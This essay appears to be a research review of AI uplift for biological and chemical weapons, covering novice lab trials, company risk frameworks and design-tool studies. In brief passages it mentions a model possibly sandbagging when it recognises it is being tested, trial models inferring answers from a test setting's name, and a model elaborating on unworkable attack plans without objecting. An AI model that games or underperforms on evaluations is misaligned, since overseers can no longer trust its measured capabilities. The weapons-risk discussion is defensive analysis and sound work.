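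The loop is expensive because a store of a million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs, and almost all of them are worthless. Gwern roughly guesses that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and that a good solution to a single task might cost a hundred times as much. A program could save money by drawing only pairs that look related, but he suspects the most valuable connections may be between things that look unrelated.

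Testing the worthless ideas that the critic wrongly passes could cost more than the computing. Suppose that one pair in 100,000 holds a valuable idea, and that the critic passes all of these but also one worthless pair in every thousand. A million pairs would then produce ten valuable ideas and about a thousand worthless ones. A proof checker could reject the worthless ones at almost no cost in mathematics, but in medicine researchers might have to run a thousand trials like the one that tested fish oil on 32 patients.

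Gwern offered the loop as a possible answer to Patel's question of why language models had not made a breakthrough. Language models have made several since, but the famous ones settled problems that mathematicians had posed decades earlier. Those successes show that models can search well when someone gives them a target, but they don't show whether random pairing would work.

### Whether automated research would stay close to home

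*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) argues that AI could make research less adventurous. In its model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but pay more when they succeed. AI improves the odds for distant combinations, so as firms hand over more tasks to it, they at first choose more distant ideas. Past a certain point they return to small improvements, and in the limit of full automation the distance they choose shrinks to zero.

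The last result follows directly from a formula that Bazzichi and his co-authors assume for the power of AI in research:

power = m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1−κ)

Here m is the AI's productivity, α is the share of tasks it does, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. When no human tasks are left, α is 1 and the last factor is zero, so the power is zero however productive the AI is. The paper justifies this on the grounds that AI favours well-explored fields with plenty of data, and that firms with similar AI will duplicate each other's work. Those are good reasons to expect some loss of originality, but not a total loss. The formula also gives zero as α approaches zero. Taken literally, this means that people working without AI would never combine distant ideas, yet Einstein connected gravity with geometry without a computer.

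Bazzichi and colleagues analyse another version, in which AI's power simply rises with its share of the tasks. In their main simulation the distance still peaks, when AI does about 80 per cent of the work, but this time because rivals who also have AI overtake each invention sooner, which leaves less time to profit from a risky project. Knowledge still keeps growing because discoveries come more often, though with other settings its growth eventually slows. Someone planning an attack has no monopoly profits to protect, so this caution would not apply to them.

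Most studies of people doing research with AI have found that they combine more distant ideas. NYU Stern describes a study of American firms' patents from 2005 to 2023 in which AI helped inventors join fields that had seemed incompatible. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu compared firms that installed AI products with firms that had not. The adopters later filed more patents. A larger share of these built on the firm's own technology, but the patents were also more original and spanned more distant fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, which covers 80 fields from 2000 to 2022, reports that AI had a positive effect on novelty and impact overall but a negative one in a few fields. All of this research involved people, so it cannot establish what full automation would do.

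### Old parts in new drugs

Easy recombination might also do harm by drawing researchers away from the search for new ingredients. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) studies this in patented anti-allergy drugs, where the ingredients are unusually easy to identify. Chemists describe a small drug molecule by its functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine its properties. Teng counts a drug as novel if it contains a functional group that no earlier drug had, and as a recombination if it puts known groups together for the first time.

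Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were recombinations and 13 per cent were novel. The recombinations were made up of the 35 per cent of new drugs that used only groups the firm had used before and the 44 per cent that borrowed at least one group from another firm. Novel drugs became rarer over time but were worth more, judging by citations and by how the stock market reacted to the patents of drugs that later entered clinical trials. Recombination is also common outside drugs. Jones cites research showing that new combinations of existing technologies rose from half of American patents in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

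Teng concludes that recombination sustains growth. In his model, removing it cuts growth by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero, because new ingredients become ever harder to find. The evidence that novelty falls while recombination rises is stronger than the evidence that this growing scarcity is the cause. The same pattern would also appear if easy recombination were drawing firms away from new ingredients. Teng rules this out by assuming that, as the pool of known ingredients expands, firms that look for new ones increasingly hit on ingredients that others have already found.

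The figures do show how much people can make from old parts. A drug made entirely of familiar groups can still be a new molecule with new effects. A system that could never invent a new group could therefore have designed most of these drugs, but it could not have known which of them worked. Drug companies screen up to millions of molecules at the start of a project, and only a few pass even that stage.

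### Cheap tests and expensive ones

If these models are right, AI's speed and scale matter most where tests are quick and easy to run. If a computer can test one pair per second, 10,000 computers could test the 153 million pairs in round seven of the table in just over four hours. A laboratory that runs 100 tests a day would need about 4,200 years.

Testing also limits the gain from faster thinking. An AI that thinks instantly would make a project ten times as fast if it takes nine days of thought and one day of testing, but only about 11 per cent faster if it takes one day of thought and nine of testing. Running a million copies of the AI doesn't help unless there are more laboratories for them to use.

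Attacks on software are among the easiest to find by search, because an attacker can often try a method on a private copy of the program and see at once whether it works. Weapons made from germs or chemicals are harder to search for, since each test takes materials, equipment and time, and may attract attention. A plan to conquer a country is the hardest of the three to find this way, because testing it properly takes an army or years of preparation, and a failed attempt warns the defenders. AI could still help choose among such plans, but it would have to rely on prediction with very little feedback.

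An accurate simulation can make ideas easier to test, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold had to learn from structures that laboratories had already measured, and no comparable record exists for most ways of seizing power.

Attackers may also need far fewer tests than an economy does, because they can stop at the first method that is good enough, while growth requires a constant supply of better ideas. If one candidate in a hundred works, finding one that works takes about a hundred tests on average, however many combinations there are. Someone who copies a method that has already worked can skip the search and needs only the skill and materials to carry it out.

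## Known biological and chemical weapons: what AI adds for people who lack the skill

Past weapons programmes mostly used known agents, and copying one takes no discovery. But the people doing it still have to obtain the agent, produce enough of it, keep it effective and deliver it, without getting hurt or caught. That takes skill, materials and an organisation that can keep a secret.

All of these steps have to work. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the plan succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 per cent, the plan succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. If AI makes four steps certain but the attacker cannot get the materials for the fifth, the plan never succeeds. How much AI adds therefore depends on which steps it helps with and which steps have stopped people before.

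### What limited past programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and members with science degrees. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. In one attempt it released a harmless strain used to make vaccines. It had more success with a nerve agent, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Even then, the agent was impure, the method of release was crude, and the factory built to make the agent in bulk never worked as planned.

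Both kinds of weapon were decades old, so a lack of new science did not hold the cult back. A competent adviser might have caught some of its mistakes, but others came from how it ran its projects. Its leaders kept switching from one weapon to another, gave important jobs to people they trusted, and rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for decades at an army laboratory. He died in 2008, before any trial, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one trained person with access to a government laboratory did what a rich cult could not, and AI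 would have added little to his skills.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had trained people, materials and state backing. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. In 1979, an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Yet Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that the programme was slow and wasteful. One new plant took years to reproduce a weapon that another Soviet site had already developed, even though the new plant had written instructions and some experienced staff. Secrecy made such problems worse because scientists at one institute often could not talk to those at another.

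Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. If she is right, a chatbot that writes out instructions provides only what the Soviet plant already had. But a chatbot's user can also describe what went wrong and ask what to try next, which isn't possible with a manual.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

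In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether this kind of help works. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

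Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was harmless. They received safety training, a four-hour lesson on using AI, and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

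The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

With so few finishers in either group, the result doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

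The AI group tended to do somewhat better on other measures. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded roughly six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA.

Because they had little data, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely. The 1.42 is a prediction for a further task of the same type and doesn't mean that 1.42 times as many people finished the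 workflow with AI.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

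Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which a weapon would require. In those respects, the success rates overstate what a novice could do alone. However, participants could not email an expert or ask a question on a forum, which a real attacker could do.

Most specialists had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came in. The median guess was that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists in the sample, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of good predictions on many subjects, were the most accurate group.

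After the forecasters learned the results, their median probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, whether deliberately or through a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would put it at 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without. Even a fivefold gain in novices' success rate would thus only roughly double the forecasters' original estimate, which suggests that they see several other obstacles between a skilled novice and an epidemic.

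### How much of the failure came from bad advice

The trial's result could mean that text cannot teach the hands-on part of laboratory work, or only that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks, and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out which. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found.

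Fewer participants finished the DNA task with AI than without it. Before starting the lab work, they had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. A language model ought to be most useful for this part, because it is purely desk work.

The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with ordering the right materials. But many of them had ordered a whole range of pieces, including wrong ones, and the notebooks show that they often went on to use the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, going by each person's last attempt:

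| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

At most 29 of the 77 reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. That is a high rate for untaught beginners. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task.

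The real number would probably have been lower, because people who noticed the right plan may also have been more careful in carrying it out. The DNA task was only one of the three central ones, so better advice on it would not have gotten 25 people through the whole workflow. Still, the recount weakens the idea that poor manual skill was the main problem, because much of the failure happened before the hands-on work began.

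Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible but needs testing. In a piece for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who helped run the first trial writes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The researcher would like to see such trials about twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

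### Trials on paper

AI helps people far more when they only have to answer questions or write plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems, some allowing up to 13 hours of work, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. With access to several leading models of 2025, these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four sets of problems where the two could be compared.

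The comparison somewhat favours the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so they still got most answers wrong. (Those rates differ by a factor of only 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment.) The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Some users must have overruled good answers, or asked in a way that produced bad ones.

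Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar result for written laboratory plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those who used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent with AI, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

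Transformer also reports that in AISI's internal studies, beginners completed difficult laboratory work with help from a language model. This may not contradict Active Site's trial, where novices also succeeded, both with AI and without it. We would need a success rate and a comparison group to tell whether AISI's result differs from Active Site's.

Part of the gap between written answers and laboratory results is that carrying out a plan takes weeks of small decisions. A novice who gets one wrong piece of advice among twenty good ones has no way to tell which is wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in the benchmarks on which models beat virologists, using technical language, and that a novice wouldn't know to ask them.

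A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small desk trial that compared novices using the company's new model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. This measures what one more model adds when others are already available. The difference could be close to zero even if both models help a great deal, so each release in a series could look harmless while the total help available to novices rises. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

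Trained biologists also write better plans with AI. To test its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus. Other scientists had already published the method. Graders scored each plan and checked it for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the six who had only the internet.

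None of the plans was fully viable. Those written with the model contained 4.3 fatal errors on average, and even the best had two. Plans written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The comparison group had only six people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Anthropic adds that there would still be a significant gap between writing a perfect plan and carrying it out, because this work is hard even for experts.

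In a separate trial, ten biologists used the same model to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without objecting. Anthropic reports no comparison group for this trial, so the results show how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

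Researchers have done much less testing on chemical weapons, although Aum's chemical weapons killed people and its biological weapons apparently did not. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two experts in defence against chemical weapons, whose impressions resembled those of the biologists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, counts three such experts. Nothing like the Active Site trial seems to exist for chemistry, and success at growing cells is poor evidence of whether a novice could make a poison without being poisoned.

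### What a novice can learn without a teacher

The dispute over tacit knowledge is older than language models. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about buyers and sellers acting on knowledge they cannot fully put into words, and to Michael Polanyi, who applied it to science. People in biosecurity came to find the idea reassuring, because if the crucial skills can't be written down, they can't be downloaded.

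SecureBio scientists attacked this comfort in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, complain that people use one term for everything from handling a pipette, the tool for measuring out tiny volumes, to an expert's feel for why an experiment failed. They separate these skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
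|---|---|
| Handling basic equipment, keeping samples sterile | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These estimates come from people with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not from an experiment. Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and medical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. Most of those students had teachers, so the numbers show that basic skills are common,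 but not that people learn them alone.

The Active Site trial provides better evidence on that question, and some of it favours Jia and colleagues. More than half of the people without AI or a teacher managed to grow cells within eight weeks. This surprised Hong and colleagues, because experts had thought people learn this task from a mentor. The recount of the DNA task also favours Jia and colleagues.

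Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples concern different skills, however. The Soviet plant struggled to make a process work in a new place and on a large scale, with knowledge spread over many people, rather than with basic laboratory technique. Jia and colleagues call knowledge shared in this way "communal tacit knowledge", and no uplift trial has tested it, since participants mostly worked alone on small, separate tasks. It is also unclear how much of it a terrorist would need, because a terrorist may be content with a weapon that works once, whereas a state wants a large and reliable arsenal.

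The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a known agent requires expert judgement. If it does, current models are a weak substitute for an expert, because Anthropic's graders found Mythos Preview's judgement lacking. If it doesn't, a patient person can overcome inexperience in months, with or without AI.

In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey give the example of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist who had no real scientific training but taught himself some difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. His notes describe many practical problems that he solved along the way. Brent and McKelvey think this work was more complex than handling cells and animal viruses.

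The case shows that a determined amateur can learn hard practical work from text. It does not show how often this happens, because the amateurs who gave up or failed did not publish their notes. A bomb also differs from a virus, which a novice cannot see and which can die without any visible sign.

Machines may eventually take over some of the handwork. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request needs little practical skill, but skilled people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and helped when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells. Turner notes that there is no evidence so far that it would let a novice do dangerous work.

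### Novices, experts and the people in between

Most trials have studied novices, partly because there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 340 such people. If 200,000 Americans have doctorates in biology, the expected number among them would be only 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,700 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

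That ratio is not absurd. If an expert's chance of success were 2 per cent and a novice's one in 100,000, experts would still be slightly more dangerous as a group. But if AI raised the novice's chance to one in 1,000, novices as a group would become about 85 times as dangerous as experts. These numbers are invented, but they show why small changes in a novice's chance of success matter. No trial with 153 people could detect a change of that size.

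There are also good reasons to worry about experts first. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 people with doctorates gained 0.88 points out of ten for accuracy and 50 students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. If this pattern holds, a trial with novices will detect the danger late. Past attackers were also seldom novices. Aum put people with scientific training in charge of its weapons, and the main suspect in the anthrax case was a leading specialist.

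A specialist may have little left to learn about a known agent, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Similarly, several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least, although one warned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field.

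People with some training, between novices and specialists, therefore look like the most worrying group. Someone with a biology degree can already do the basic work and catch some bad advice, but may lack a few particular pieces of knowledge, which language models are best at supplying. There are also far more such people than specialists. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic went further for Mythos 5, writing that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

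Laboratory evidence on any of this is missing. By May 2026 researchers had published at least 11 trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks, but none had tested trained biologists in a laboratory. No such trial seems to have appeared since. METR's author wants pilot studies to begin now but says they are difficult because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ a great deal from one another, so a fair comparison might require each expert to do one task with AI and a similar one without it.

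The evidence on actual misuse also points to trained people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that all five biological cases involved researchers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that they had got around a block on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their work. But Anthropic was not certain what they were trying to do, and at least one of them wanted help with a grant application, which would be unusual for a terrorist. Five cases caught by one company are also not enough to show who misuses AI most often.

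AI could also reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot, though no trial has measured this effect. Aum had to find its scientists among its own believers, and the Soviet Union had to hide its scientists' work from one another. Every specialist a group recruits might talk to the police. If a model can replace some of those specialists, a small group can have more expertise without taking that risk. A company that runs the model may notice and report the group, but no company monitors a model that runs on the group's own computers.

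## New biological and chemical agents: what discovery would add

Among the weapons in this debate, the case that a discovery is required is strongest for new agents, meaning ones that somebody has designed or altered. Anyone who copies a known agent can rely on what others have recorded about it, and so can the people trying to stop them. A new agent has no such record, so doctors have no treatment ready for it and its maker cannot be sure that it works.

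### Access and severity

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models mainly make existing knowledge available to people who lack it. Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist, for instance, may have confused a bacterium with the poison it produces, a mistake that ChatGPT could correct as of June 2023. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to design proteins or other biological agents. They could increase the worst harm that even the most capable group can cause.

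A rough formula shows how access and severity combine:

expected deaths a year = number of attackers × each one's yearly chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose that 100 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. A language model that makes every group ten times as likely to succeed raises this to a million. A design tool that lets one group attempt an epidemic that kills a billion people, at the original odds, adds about 100,000. If all 100 groups have both tools, the expected toll is 100 million a year. These figures are invented to illustrate why Sandbrink thought it crucial to watch how the two kinds of tool interact.

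Information that is new only to the user can widen access to biological and chemical agents, but extending what the best-equipped experts can do usually takes something new to the world.

A new agent need not be deadlier than existing ones to appeal more to states. In the 1960s the United States left its biological weapons out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. Sandbrink thinks that AI might make such weapons more attractive to states by making them more predictable or limiting them to a chosen area or population.

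He called most of these risks speculative. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and designing a pathogen would still take skill, time and money. Experts seem to worry more about access than about severity. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed over 100 specialists in national security in 2026. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons or will within three years, and they saw the main threat as the help it offers to less-skilled groups and states.

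### How companies separate known threats from new ones

The leading AI companies publish policies that list the capabilities that require stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats". It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have made the risk small enough. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

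A model can also reach the Critical level without helping to invent anything if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a threat from start to finish without human intervention, whether the agent is new or already known and regulated. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a relevant test. GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in November, had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results, with no guidance once it had started. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

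Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, also has one level for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new ones. The higher level is named for novelty but defined by the size of the harm. It covers significant help (to expert teams with moderate resources, for example) with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has only one critical level for these weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm, whether or not the agent is new.

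| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps novices with known threats | Helps experts with a new threat, or makes a known or new one without human help |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Helps expert teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources to cause severe harm | None |

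Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies can classify the same model differently. A model that is useful only to experts, and helps them cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19 with a known virus, would meet Anthropic's definition of the higher level. It would meet neither of OpenAI's definitions, because High concerns novices and Critical concerns new threats or full automation.

OpenAI's lower level also doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the model deserves the Critical rating but is not confident. One of his worries is that it may recognise when it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

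### From a computed design to a working one

Three demonstrations have shaped the debate about design tools, and only one of them involved making anything physical. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small American drug company, reported the first in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They normally used their software to find molecules that are safe as well as useful. When they had it look for toxic ones instead, it proposed some 40,000 in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data and many molecules that appeared to be new.

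Urbina's team made none of the new molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The software arrived at real weapons by itself, which suggests that its predictions had some value. But this doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make.

The second demonstration did produce something that works, as Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues describe in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025). Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The researchers used models trained on DNA instead of text to write complete phage genomes, starting from one small, well-studied phage. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 were working viruses. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural phage, and a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that resisted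 it.

One success in about 19 attempts is enough for a laboratory that can test designs on dishes of bacteria. Someone designing a human disease could not test 300 candidates on people, and cells and animals are imperfect substitutes. The phage's genome is about 5,400 letters long, shorter than those of most viruses that cause human epidemics. King and his colleagues also chose models whose developers had excluded viruses of people, animals and plants from the training data.

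The third demonstration tested the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA, in which they compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous agents. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Some screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

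This study was done entirely on computers, so it cannot show how many of the altered proteins would still be harmful. They were designed to do exactly what the originals do, so although they were new to defenders, they were not a meaningful discovery.

Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that language models might one day outperform specialised tools at biological design. General-purpose models can now do at least some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests produced evidence that the designs attach to five different intended targets. Many medicines work by attaching to a target.

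GPT-6 Astra nevertheless failed a related test in September, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. It saw sets of five similar proteins and had to say which would attach to a given target. Nobody told the model that only one in each set did. It scored zero, and an earlier model scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some trial versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting that there was a single right answer. The two results are compatible if it is easier to produce a few working designs among many than to predict which will work, in which case even a good designer would still need to test the designs in a laboratory.

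Language models can also rebuild specialised tools. SecureBio tests this by having models reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6 Astra that does not refuse requests reached 83 per cent of the published performance. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports 78 to 107 per cent for its successor on the same test, depending on the task. If a model can rebuild a tool from a paper, keeping the tool private offers less protection. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

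### Originality as a warning sign

OpenAI has started to measure originality as a possible hazard, whereas Patel had asked about discoveries to find out how intelligent language models are. Turner describes two of the company's new tests for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new computational methods, such as ones that predict how stable a protein is or which phages infect which bacteria. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. The company reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody anticipated.

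Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which ideas will work. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results from 2025 and 2026. For each one, the model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. A model that predicted results accurately could save researchers many experiments, and it could do the same for someone developing a weapon. But 21 results are too few to detect any but a large effect. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 15 right about once in 25 attempts.

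Neither test measures dangerous novelty directly, because an original computational method can be harmless and an established one might still yield a dangerous new agent. A test in OpenAI's September card comes closer, because it concerns how viruses evolve to get past their hosts' defences. It uses phages, which infect bacteria, so the answers are not dangerous in themselves. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which rises as a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. After consulting 14 outside experts and others, OpenAI provisionally set 9.40 as the level that would worry it. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13, and a version that does not refuse requests scored 12.58. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, Astra gave the actual changes about a fortieth of the probability that a score of 9.40 implies.

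GPT-6.2 Astra seems little better at biology than its predecessor. Mowshowitz sees small net progress on the tests for the Critical level and a slight decline on those for the High level. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up, although the model scored about 61 per cent on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent.

Two experts in pandemic science tested the model's ideas more directly. They used a version without safeguards and gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI had settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Originality in mathematics evidently does not guarantee originality about biological threats, even when the task requires only recombination.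 The details of the exercise are secret, for good reason, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the experts' standard was.

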